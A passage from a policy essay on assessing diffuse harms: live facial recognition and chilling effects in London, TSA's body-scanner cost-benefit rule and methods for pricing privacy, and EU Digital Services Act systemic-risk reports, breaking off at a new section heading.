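The Met did cite surveys of public opinion. In one for the ICO, 82 percent of people found police use of the technology acceptable, and 60 percent accepted scanning everyone in a crowd to find one person. In another, by the London Policing Ethics Panel, 57 percent found it acceptable and about a third had concerns about their privacy. The panel also reported that 38 percent of Londoners aged 16 to 24 would stay away from events where the police used it, but the Met left this out of its summary of the survey. Like the surveys after the Snowden disclosures, this one may overstate the chilling effect, but it gave the Met a rough estimate of its size.

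The 2024 policy is an improvement, because officers must at least consider people who stay away. However, the passages the judges quoted contain no evidence about how many people cameras deter and no method of estimating it, which makes the assessment very hard to do well. Suppose the police scan 100,000 people around a march and make 32 arrests, the average rate in London. If the cameras deter another 100 people, about three stay away for each arrest. If they deter 10,000, more than 300 stay away for each arrest. Many officers would approve the first operation and refuse the second, but the quoted guidance gives them no way to tell which one they are planning.

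It is also unclear whether an officer has ever refused a deployment because of chilling effects. The most prominent decision not to use the cameras concerned Unite the Kingdom, an anti-immigration march of more than 110,000 people in London in September 2025. Asked why it had used facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival but not at the march, the Metropolitan Police said it had no intelligence of a threat to public safety, and did not mention chilling effects. According to Biometric Update's *London police face questions after not deploying LFR at far-right rally*, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the force had not used the technology at any protest so far and called this "one of the safeguards".

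That safeguard ended after eight months, in May 2026, when Unite the Kingdom marched again and the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that the force now had intelligence of a possible threat, and that Big Brother Watch objected to identity checks becoming a condition of free speech. In a statement quoted by LADbible, the Met said it would use the cameras in a part of Camden that people were likely to travel through, away from the route and the places where marchers gathered.

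This probably spared many marchers from being scanned, and it may show that the guidance had some effect. But the arrangement could reassure someone nervous about going only if they knew about it and believed it, and they might have had to pass through Camden anyway. The Met could make its decisions much easier to judge by publishing how many deployments its officers refuse each year and why. Officers already fill in a form for every application, with a section on human rights, so this should take little extra work.

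### Surveillance impact assessments

In 2012 David Wright and Charles Raab proposed a "surveillance impact assessment", which would cover more kinds of harm than a privacy assessment and involve more of the people affected. In related work they described four nested circles of assessment. The smallest covers only an individual's privacy. The second adds the person's other freedoms and relationships, the third adds effects on groups, and the largest adds effects on society and the political system. The outer two correspond fairly well to Smuha's collective and societal harms.

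The Met's sorting of the public in 2020 belongs mostly in the smallest circle, because it starts with the people whose data the police process. The 2024 policy goes further because it considers protest and worship, which involve groups and politics as well as privacy. The main remaining difference is consultation. The Met requires a community impact assessment for each deployment, but Computer Weekly's *Met Police challenged on claim LFR supported by ‘majority of Lewisham residents’* reports that the Lewisham assessment showed minimal direct consultation with residents.

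Wright and Raab's approach would let people who avoid the cameras say so. It would not show how many do, since people who attend consultations tend to have strong opinions, and it offers no unit for weighing a missed demonstration against an arrest. A force could get a better estimate by surveying a random sample of residents before and after cameras arrive, and asking the same questions in a similar area without cameras.

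### The police's case

In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), Rowley argues that policing will fail unless officers can keep up with criminals' use of technology. By October 2025 the Met's live facial recognition cameras had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and over 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the latest year concerned violence against women and girls. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of those arrested were already wanted by the courts. In the Croydon pilot, one arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender.

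The police would have found some of these people without the cameras, so the number of arrests overstates the benefit. But an officer cannot memorise 15,000 faces, and the arrest of a violent man may protect people who never learn they were in danger. That benefit is as diffuse as many of the harms, so an assessor who wants to count diffuse harms should count it too.

The deployments also have real safeguards. Officers usually announce them in advance, and the system deletes templates almost immediately, so the cameras do not build up a record of where everybody has been, as a database like Clearview's might. A person must check each alert, and under the policy an alert alone is not enough for an arrest. The Equality and Human Rights Commission agrees that responsible use of the technology can help prevent crime.

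Cameras may also encourage some people to go out. Under the policy, officers are to consider whether a deployment would reassure people that they can exercise their rights safely, and half of those in the ethics panel's survey said the technology would make them feel safer. Someone who avoids the carnival because she fears knives might go if she thought the police were catching people who carry them. If so, an assessor needs to know how many people cameras encourage as well as how many they deter.

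Critics reply that Parliament should weigh these effects. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, points out that no Act of Parliament specifically authorises live facial recognition. The police rely on their general common law powers, data protection law and their own policies. A Home Office consultation on new rules closed in February 2026.

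Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Met plans to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026. Holgate and Farbey had refused to consider the consequences of permanent cameras because that would involve speculation. In *Bridges*, the trial judges had found the scanning proportionate partly because the police had used the cameras for a limited time. A shop assistant who passes the Oxford Street cameras twice a day, 220 days a year, could be scanned 440 times a year. The Court of Appeal said that a negligible impact does not become weightier because it also falls on other people, but it did not consider repeated impacts on the same person.

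## Cost-benefit analysis of airport body scanners

In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal refused to multiply a negligible impact by the number of people who passed the cameras. Cost-benefit analysis allows that multiplication, and US agencies must do such an analysis for their major rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, therefore had a good opportunity to count a small loss of privacy when it wrote a rule on body scanners.

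### A court order and a long wait

Metal detectors cannot find plastic explosives. On 25 December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner over the United States with a non-metallic bomb hidden in his underwear, and early in 2010 TSA decided to make body scanners its main way of screening passengers. Ginsburg (2011) described the early machines in the appeals court ruling *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. A passenger stood in the scanner for several seconds while it produced a crude image of her unclothed body, which an officer in a separate room examined and then deleted. Passengers could ask for a pat-down instead, but many did not know this.

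The campaign group EPIC argued that the scanners were unconstitutional and that TSA should have consulted the public before using them. The court rejected the constitutional argument but agreed about the consultation. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that hardly any other regulatory procedure placed such a direct and significant burden on so many people. The number of people affected helped EPIC's case, although a widely shared grievance usually weakens a claim to standing. The court let TSA keep using the scanners while the agency wrote a rule.

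TSA proposed a rule on body scanners in March 2013. In October 2015 the court gave the agency 30 days to produce a schedule for finishing it, according to EPIC's *D.C. Circuit Orders TSA to Produce Schedule for Final Rule on Body Scanners* (2015), and the final rule appeared in March 2016. By then Congress had dealt with the worst of the original complaint by requiring software that shows every passenger as the same generic outline, and TSA and the manufacturer had removed the 247 X-ray scanners that could not run it. The remaining intrusion was smaller. A passenger raises her arms while a machine searches under her clothes, and an officer may then touch any place it flags.

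### What TSA put in dollars

TSA's final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), estimates the scanners' cost from 2008 to 2017 relative to continuing to rely on metal detectors.

| Cost | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Officers' time | 1,255.98 |
| Equipment | 548.39 |
| Training | 306.61 |
| Passengers' time | 28.99 |
| Electricity (TSA and airports) | 4.44 |
| Removal of old scanners by the manufacturer | 1.90 |
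| Total | 2,146.31 |

The $28.99 million cost to passengers covers only people who refuse the scanner. TSA estimated that each of them waits 70 seconds for an officer of the same sex and then spends 80 seconds being patted down. It valued those 150 seconds at $1.88, based on average wages. A passenger who dislikes the scanner but walks into it anyway adds nothing to the total, because TSA put a price on the time spent avoiding the intrusion but not on the intrusion itself.

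The figures are also less certain than they look. TSA estimated the yearly cost at $295.56 million in its proposal, then lowered the estimate to $204.57 million in the final rule, mainly because it recalculated how many hours officers spend operating the scanners.

### The break-even calculation

TSA could not estimate how many attacks the scanners would prevent, so it could not quantify their benefits. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, asked for at least a break-even analysis, and TSA added one. In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large an unknown benefit would have to be to cover the known costs, and the reader judges whether a benefit of that size is likely.

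TSA imagined a bomber destroying each of five kinds of aircraft. An Airbus A320 holds 156 people including crew, and was 85 percent full on average, so about 133 people would die. TSA valued each death at $9.1 million and added $97.9 million for the aircraft and the emergency response:

156 × 0.85 × $9.1 million + $97.9 million ≈ $1,305 million

$1,305 million ÷ $204.57 million a year ≈ 6.4 years

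The scanners would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented one such attack every 6.4 years. For the other aircraft, the interval ranged from 5.25 years for a small Boeing 737 to 23.5 years for the large Airbus A380.

The $9.1 million is the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $910 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death. TSA therefore already calculated the scanners' benefits by adding up small amounts across many people, none of whom can be named in advance.

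A prevented attack here means one that would have succeeded without the scanners. If the scanners stop only half of the bombers who would otherwise get through, such bombers must try twice as often for TSA to break even. TSA cited four plots from 2001 to 2012 to support its case, but none of the bombs went through an American checkpoint. The shoe bomber boarded in Paris and the underwear bomber in Amsterdam, the printer-cartridge bombs travelled as cargo, and an informant handed over the last device before anyone could use it.

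TSA replied to its critics that the scanners also deter attacks, which is plausible. But it cited the lack of successful attacks as evidence for the scanners, and by that reasoning no quiet period could count against them. The critics have a similar difficulty, because if the true rate is one attack every 20 years, they can learn very little from ten years without one.

### What happened to privacy

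The White House's instructions for cost-benefit analysis, which TSA followed, say that a break-even analysis can also show how large an unpriced cost must be to cancel out a rule's net benefits. TSA quoted this part several times but calculated only how large the benefits had to be for the rule to break even. It said it could not put a dollar value on the "perceived loss of privacy", and that no member of the public had suggested a method.

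The full analysis appears in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI v. DHS No. 16 1135 Joint Appendix Volume 1* (2016), a collection of court documents. The analysis's passage on privacy mostly lists safeguards, beginning with TSA's removal of the machines that showed individual bodies. That was an improvement on the earlier scanners, but TSA had chosen to measure costs against metal detectors, which never showed anybody's body. Harper, Mueller and Stewart had already criticized the proposed rule in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2013), arguing that TSA took the scanners as given in order to deny their effects on privacy.

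In the final rule's summary tables, TSA listed "no additional perceived privacy concerns" as an advantage of keeping metal detectors, but did not list privacy as a disadvantage of the scanners. In the accounting statement, it described the unquantified benefits in a sentence and wrote "N/A" for unquantified costs. It also entered zero for costs that it could count but not express in dollars, although it could at least have counted the scans.

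TSA could have included privacy in its break-even calculation without knowing what privacy is worth. Its figures imply roughly 200 million scans a year. It put the time cost of opting out in 2015 at $4.12 million, or $1.88 per person, which works out to about 2.2 million people, and it estimated that about 1 percent of passengers opt out. The table adds a hypothetical dollar value for lost privacy to the yearly cost and recalculates the break-even interval.

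| Loss per scan | Yearly cost, in millions | Years per averted attack, Boeing 737-700 | Years per averted attack, Airbus A380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $205 | 5.3 | 23.5 |
| 10 cents | $225 | 4.8 | 21.4 |
| $1 | $405 | 2.7 | 11.9 |
| $5 | $1,205 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

A privacy loss of 10 cents per scan hardly matters, because it is less than a quarter of the 45 cents per scan by which TSA revised its own costs between the two versions. At $5 per scan, the scanners would have to prevent the loss of a small Boeing more than once a year to break even. An official therefore needs to know whether the loss is closer to 10 cents or to $5, but doesn't need a precise figure.

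Counting a diffuse harm can also show that it is small. The old X-ray scanners gave each passenger at most 0.05 microsieverts of radiation, and TSA left out the health cost because the dose was negligible for any individual. If the machines had scanned 100 million people a year, the doses would have totaled at most 5 sieverts. At the usual estimate of a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that is a quarter of a death a year, valued at about $2.3 million. Nobody knows whether the risk stays proportional to dose at such low levels, but even if it does, TSA's omission made little difference.

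The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, and others challenged the final rule in court, partly because they thought TSA had neglected privacy. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in a three-paragraph memorandum, *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017). The judges deferred to TSA's judgement on national security and found that the agency had responded adequately to the objections.

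### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

TSA could have tried to price privacy by measuring either willingness to pay or willingness to accept. Willingness to pay is the most someone would pay to gain something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. The two should be nearly equal for a mug or a pen, but they can differ greatly for privacy.

Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested this with about 350 mall shoppers in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). The shoppers received gift cards for answering a survey. One card was worth $10 and anonymous, while the other was worth $12 but let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Some shoppers got the $10 card and could exchange it for the $12 one, while others got the $12 card and could exchange it for the $10 one. Both groups therefore faced the same choice between anonymity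 and an extra $2.

Among people who started with the anonymous card, 52 percent kept it, while only 10 percent of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. Another group chose between the two cards without being given either first. In that group, 42 percent chose the anonymous card when it came first, compared with 27 percent when it came second.

The experiment tested only one price, so it cannot establish an average value for anonymity. Some shoppers may also have kept the card they were holding to avoid the bother of swapping it. But that should not have affected the group that simply chose a card, and its answers still moved by 15 points. This suggests that many people had no settled price in mind. In a 2019 survey by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein, the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but wanted $80 a month to allow access to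 it.

Several things could explain such gaps. A person's wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. Most people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and they can't buy a replacement for lost privacy. Some may also name a huge sum because they think nobody should be offering to buy privacy.

The choice between the two measures depends on who had the right to begin with. If passengers are entitled to board a plane without a machine searching under their clothes, TSA is taking something from them and should ask how much compensation they would accept. If flying comes with a duty to submit to any effective search, TSA should ask how much they would pay to be excused. Surveys cannot settle who had the right, but the answer could move the loss from one row of the table to another.

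### What passengers' behaviour reveals

Economists often prefer to study what people do rather than what they say. TSA's 2013 proposed rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, reports that fewer than 2 percent of passengers had chosen a pat-down since 2009. Passengers who chose the scanner may still dislike it intensely, because the alternative is having a stranger run their hands over one's body. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the scanners bother few people.

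Some travellers pay about $85 for five years of TSA PreCheck, whose members usually walk through a metal detector instead of a body scanner. The fee doesn't measure how much they value avoiding the scanner, because members also get shorter queues and keep their shoes on.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that the scanners would lead some travellers to drive instead of fly, which is much more dangerous. Some commenters on the rule predicted as many as 500 extra road deaths a year. If each death is valued at $9.1 million, about 22 extra deaths would equal the cost of the scanners. TSA replied that it had seen no credible evidence of such an effect. It said the study its critics cited, which found a 6 percent fall in demand for flights, concerned earlier and broader security measures.

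TSA was right about the study. However, it used its screening records to determine who was affected, and those records don't include people who have stopped flying. For the same reason, the Metropolitan Police's early assessment missed people who avoided its cameras.

### Contingent valuation after the *Exxon Valdez*

When behaviour doesn't show how much people value something, economists can ask them directly. In contingent valuation surveys, people say what they would pay for something they cannot buy, such as a clean coastline. The method became famous and controversial after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989.

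Fishermen could claim for the fish they had failed to catch, but no market price measured the loss to millions of Americans who were upset about a coast they would never visit. Alaska hired Richard Carson and other economists to measure that loss. Their interviewers told 1,043 people across the country about the damage and about a plan for escort ships that would prevent another such spill for ten years. They then asked each person whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120.

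About two-thirds said yes at $10 and about a third at $120. The researchers estimated that the median household would pay $31, which comes to $2.8 billion across roughly 91 million households. In 1991 Exxon agreed to pay $900 million to settle the state and federal governments' civil claims.

Exxon had a strong interest in discrediting the method, and paid for a conference in 1992 at which several economists attacked it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration then asked a panel led by the Nobel-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on such surveys. The panel concluded in 1993 that the surveys could provide a starting point for assessing damages, but only if they met demanding conditions.

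Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably in person, and ask for a yes or no vote on a specific plan at a specific price. They should ask what people would pay rather than what they would accept as compensation, because the amount people would pay is usually lower. They should remind people that paying would leave them with less money for other things, and that other unspoiled places exist. They should also allow "don't know" as an answer, check whether people understood the questions, and show that people would pay more to prevent more damage.

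Jerry Hausman, an MIT economist and early critic of contingent valuation, wrote in 2012 that the method had gone "from dubious to hopeless". He argued that people say they would pay more than they actually would, that willingness to pay and willingness to accept compensation differ by far more than economic theory can explain, and that answers barely respond to the size of the problem. William Desvousges and colleagues had asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Hausman thought that many respondents were inventing their answers on the spot, and that it was better to have no estimate than a bad one.

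The bird study is weaker evidence than it looks, because its questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population. Someone thinking in percentages might reasonably treat all three as tiny. Carson replied to the critics that carefully designed surveys usually find higher values for larger benefits. The objection that respondents only promise to pay, and nobody collects the money, is harder to answer.

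TSA could have run a survey that met most of the panel's conditions. It might have asked a random sample of adults, including those who no longer fly, whether they would pay an extra 25 cents, $1 or $5 per flight to go through a metal detector instead of a body scanner. It would have been hard to get people to judge privacy alone. Someone who thinks metal detectors miss bombs will say no out of fear, even if the interviewer asks her to assume equal safety. Secret or complicated surveillance would be even harder to survey, because people would be valuing something they had just heard of, and those who mind it most may refuse to talk to the interviewer.

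### When one person's data reveals another's

Instead of using a survey, an official could look at what people accept for their data in a market or a lawsuit. The Clearview settlement might pay a Texan 7 cents, but that figure depends on what the company is worth and what the lawyers could negotiate, so it is a poor measure of the loss. *Too Much Data*, a 2022 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, uses a model to show that even a freely agreed price can be far too low.

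In their model, a company offers people money for their data, and each person's data also reveals something about others. This is a data externality, and it gives a more exact form to Ben-Shahar's idea of data pollution. Each person compares what the company will know about her if she sells with what it will know anyway. The lowest price she will accept is:

price = v × (what the company knows if she sells − what it knows if she refuses)

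Here v is how much she minds the company knowing one more unit of information about her. The more other people have already revealed, the smaller the difference in brackets and the cheaper her data.

Suppose a company wants the DNA of two sisters, Ana and Beth. Each would lose $100 if the company knew everything in her DNA. Because the sisters share so much DNA, either one's sample reveals 60 percent of what the company wants to know about the other. Each complete profile is worth $80 to the company, so the sisters would lose more than the company would gain, and the best outcome is that neither sells.

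Now suppose that Ana expects Beth to sell. Ana will lose $60 of privacy even if she doesn't sell, and only $40 more if she does, so she accepts anything above $40. Beth reasons the same way. The company pays $80 for two profiles worth $160, making a profit of $80. The sisters lose $200 of privacy and receive $80, so each is $60 worse off. An analyst who used the market price would record a loss of $80 when the true loss is $200.

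If the sisters trusted each other, they could do better by both refusing. But the company could then offer Ana slightly more than $100, enough to cover her whole loss. It would get Ana's complete profile and 60 percent of Beth's, together worth $128 to it, and Beth would lose $60 without being asked. In the full model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between companies does not fix the problem and can make it worse.

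The externality matters little for body scanners, which TSA says cannot store images, but a great deal for DNA or a face database. To correct the market price, an analyst would need to know how much one person's data reveals about others, which is hard to estimate and changes as the software improves. In the model, sharing isn't always harmful. If each profile were worth $150 to the company because the company was developing a useful drug, the sale would create more value than it destroyed, and the remaining objection would be that the sisters received too little of that value.

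### What federal guidance says

TSA followed Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, first issued in 2003. The circular tells agencies to state effects in dollars where they can and in other units where they cannot. If an effect cannot be quantified at all, the agency should describe it and explain why. An agency that cannot price cleaner rivers, for example, can report how many miles of river a rule would improve. The circular gives privacy protection as an example of an effect that may be too difficult to measure with current methods. It adds that when important effects are not valued in dollars, the option with the largest net benefit in dollars is not necessarily the best, and it recommends a break-even analysis in such cases.

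TSA did only part of this. It described its safeguards and explained that it had no way to price the loss, but it could also have reported the number of scans, as a water regulator reports miles of river.

OMB replaced the circular in November 2023, after public comment and peer review (OMB 2023). The new version lowered the standard rate for discounting future effects to 2 percent, from the 3 and 7 percent that TSA had used, and let agencies give more weight to gains and losses among poorer people. The weighting could matter for privacy because, if a rich passenger would pay $2 to avoid a scan and a poor one would pay 20 cents, an unweighted total counts the same intrusion as ten times worse for the rich passenger.

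The revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In February 2025, OMB revoked it and reinstated the 2003 version, as an executive order had directed (White House, 2025). Cordes (2026) argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the 2003 version still needs updating, with some caveats.

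For unpriced harms, the reversal probably matters less than how agencies apply the guidance. An agency following the restored circular would already include most of what TSA left out. But in the TSA case the court accepted a brief answer on privacy, so an agency has little reason to do more unless OMB's reviewers insist.

### Whether a price distorts what it measures

Some critics think that putting a price on privacy misunderstands it. A person who objects to strangers looking under her clothes may be making a claim about how others should treat her, and recording that claim as $1 treats it as an ordinary preference. Some survey respondents refuse to name a sum for this reason, and researchers often discard their answers as "protest" responses. The average can therefore exclude the people who care most about the principle.

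A price may also change behaviour. When Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli nurseries fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for the extra time. Officials who see privacy listed at 50 cents might similarly feel free to take it whenever the benefit is 51 cents. The analogy is imperfect because the parents did pay, whereas an agency can use a cost-benefit analysis to justify a rule without compensating passengers.

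TSA used a version of this objection when it suited its case. It did not put a dollar value on the fear that terrorism causes. To justify this, it quoted Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, two prominent critics of cost-benefit analysis, who thought it ridiculous to offset such fear with arbitrary numbers. A few pages later, TSA valued each passenger's life at $9.1 million, but noted that it was not suggesting a life's actual value could be stated in dollars.

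That note is a sensible answer to the critics. Pricing a life once offended many people, but it has helped agencies justify expensive rules on clean air and road safety. In the scanner rule, the entry for the loss of privacy was "N/A". The case for leaving privacy unpriced would be strong if unpriced losses reliably received serious attention. A range, such as 10 cents to $5, is a reasonable compromise because it makes officials consider the loss without claiming to know its exact size.

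### Diffuse benefits that also go uncounted

Defenders of the scanners can reply that TSA left out benefits as well. Its break-even analysis covered deaths, aircraft and emergency services, but not the fear and economic damage that follow an attack. TSA acknowledged that this omission led it to underestimate the benefits. After the attacks of September 2001, people who had never been near New York were afraid to fly. If the scanners prevent even a little of that fear, the benefit, like the loss of privacy, is small for each person but shared by many.

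TSA also left out the scanners' convenience for some passengers. Several commenters with artificial joints or other metal implants preferred the scanner because they had needed a pat-down every time they went through a metal detector to fly. If 1 percent of 200 million passengers each avoid an 80-second pat-down, the time saved is worth about $2 million a year at TSA's own value of time, without counting any benefit to their dignity. That is about half the yearly cost of the time passengers spend opting out, which TSA did count.

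Shared data can also produce knowledge that benefits people who never contributed to it. Researchers used the medical records of about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, to show that the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease. The finding was useful to patients everywhere because one person's records reveal something about other people's bodies. The sisters' DNA was so cheap for the same reason. An analyst should count these helpful externalities along with the harmful ones.

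Both sides should be measured in the same way, either by what people would pay for something or by what they would accept to give it up. In a 2019 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the median person would have needed about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Measured the same way, data privacy is worth $960 a year, so convenience seems to be worth about 18 times as much. The ratio rises to nearly 300 if the $17,500 is instead compared with the $60 a year that Winegar and Sunstein's median respondent would pay for privacy.

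Even that comparison measures the wrong benefit, because people don't have to give up search engines to keep their privacy. Hardly anyone would demand $17,500 a year to switch to DuckDuckGo. The relevant benefit is whatever a search engine gains by keeping records of its users, just as the relevant benefit of a body scanner is what it finds that a metal detector would miss.

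## EU duties to assess risks to society

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, the largest online platforms and search engines must assess certain harms to society whether or not anyone can price them. The TSA, by contrast, wrote "N/A" for a loss of privacy it could not price. The DSA duty covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists X, TikTok and the online shops Temu and AliExpress among the covered services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026.

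### What Article 34 covers

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to look for "systemic risks" in the design, functioning and use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four kinds of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
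- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

The item on civic discourse and elections comes close to what Smuha calls societal harm. A company has to consider damage to an election even if no voter can show that their own vote was changed. The law covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so a company should not wait for the damage to happen. However, the law does not define civic discourse, and DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* notes that it has no general definition of systemic risk either.

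Companies must consider the severity and probability of each risk. The law's preamble suggests that they also consider whether a risk could affect a large number of people and how hard the damage would be to undo. A platform that followed the preamble would therefore include the number of people affected, which the invented grid for the camera network left out.

After assessing the risks, a company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. It also pays an independent auditor to check its compliance each year, then publishes the assessment, the audit and its response, leaving out confidential material. Auditors sometimes disagree with their clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites.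 Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not show whether companies are keeping people safe.

### Scores without workings

Platforms usually rate a risk twice, once before safeguards (the inherent risk) and once after them (the residual risk). X describes inherent risk as "a function of probability and severity". In its third yearly assessment, TikTok rated the residual risk of negative effects on fundamental rights as "Medium". ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, found that TikTok gave no substantive information about how it had reached that rating, so outsiders could not check it.

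Two platforms can publish the same risk rating even if one relies heavily on its safeguards and the other's safeguards have no effect. Suppose both score the likelihood and severity of election manipulation from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and call any result from 8 to 12 "Medium". The first platform starts at 5 × 5 = 25, and its safeguards cut the likelihood to 2, for a residual score of 10. The second starts at 3 × 4 = 12, and its safeguards don't reduce either score. Both publish "Medium", although the first platform's score would return to 25 if its safeguards failed.

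Facebook's first published assessment divided its risks into 19 problem areas. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, found that Instagram's assessment was nearly identical. The law requires an assessment specific to each service. Meta owns both and some risks will be the same, but people use them somewhat differently.

The evidence in the reports is often a count of the company's own actions. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, or about 207,000 a day, roughly 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic videos on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all of them if there were 80 million, but fewer than one in ten if there were 800 million. The count also doesn't measure the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain when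 they can dismiss real evidence as fake.

Some of the 2026 reports describe diffuse harms. AliExpress acknowledged that generative AI had made fake reviews increasingly hard to tell from real ones. This harms every shopper a little, even those who never buy a bad product, because honest reviews become less useful. X acknowledged that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treated the risk as coming from images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of its own chatbot, Grok (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*).

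### What independent reviewers found

*From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the reports platforms published in 2024 with those from November 2025. It finds no substantive progress in how platforms assessed risks to civic discourse and elections. EPD adds that platforms mostly blamed outsiders and gave little thought to their own design. A platform can remove foreign trolls if they cause the problem, but removing them will not help much if its recommendation system rewards angry posts. Article 34 specifically requires companies to consider their recommendation systems.

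Companies often know more than they publish. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk I* compares Meta's and TikTok's EU reports with internal documents from American lawsuits and describes significant gaps between the two. In a later comparison covering Snap and YouTube, the institute found that both companies had detailed data on users' behaviour, but their EU reports omitted the figures needed to judge whether safeguards worked. However, the documents mainly concern harm to children, and a company that can count how many teenagers are scrolling late at night may still have no measure of harm to civic discourse.

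The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, publishes a yearly overview of the most prominent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) similarly criticises the first overview as largely a descriptive compilation that covered only risks that had already materialised. That would leave out many of the risks that the word "foreseeable" was meant to cover.

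A reasonable argument for letting companies assess themselves is that they have the data and know how their systems work. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* describes the process as a "virtuous loop" in which repeated rounds of assessment and criticism should improve the results, although it too calls the law's categories vague. Child safety provides some support for this idea. The European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and by the 2026 reports most companies were comparing their practices with them. But its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) had already given advice on elections, and the reviewers still found little progress the following year. Guidance is probably not enough unless companies expect someone to enforce it.

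### Counterfeit goods and a disputed election

The Commission has punished companies for poor risk assessments. In 2026 it fined Temu €200 million over the sale of illegal products. According to dig.watch's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under DSA*, Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and had significantly underestimated how likely customers were to encounter such products. In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record 550 million* (2026), the Commission treats a failure to assess and reduce systemic risks as a particularly serious breach.

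If the Commission applied the Temu decision to civic discourse, many platforms' reports could be found inadequate. A report that says only that disinformation is a problem across the internet makes much the same mistake as Temu's did. But harm to civic discourse is harder to investigate than dangerous goods, which can be bought and tested. In the Temu case, the Commission could use the results of a test in which shoppers bought toys and small electronics from the platform and checked whether they were safe.

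The case closest to a diffuse political harm, the Commission's investigation of TikTok over Romania's presidential election, has moved slowly. EFF notes that TikTok devoted eight pages of an earlier risk report to elections and civic discourse. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the election after intelligence documents alleged influence operations and local groups accused TikTok of amplifying the winner, Călin Georgescu. The Commission opened its investigation that month. It was still asking the company for evidence in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

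The Commission only has to show that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly or to take reasonable measures against it, not that TikTok changed the election result. This standard is much easier to meet than the one a US court would set for a voter seeking damages, but the delay suggests that it is still hard to meet for an election.

Elsewhere the Commission has concentrated on harms with clearer victims. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes a focus on children's safety and addictive design. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) refers to millions of such advertisements with billions of impressions in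 the EU. Even two billion impressions would be more than four for every resident. The Commission's case rests on the financial losses. Most people who saw one of the advertisements lost no money, but they may now be slower to trust a real one.

### Pressure on lawful speech

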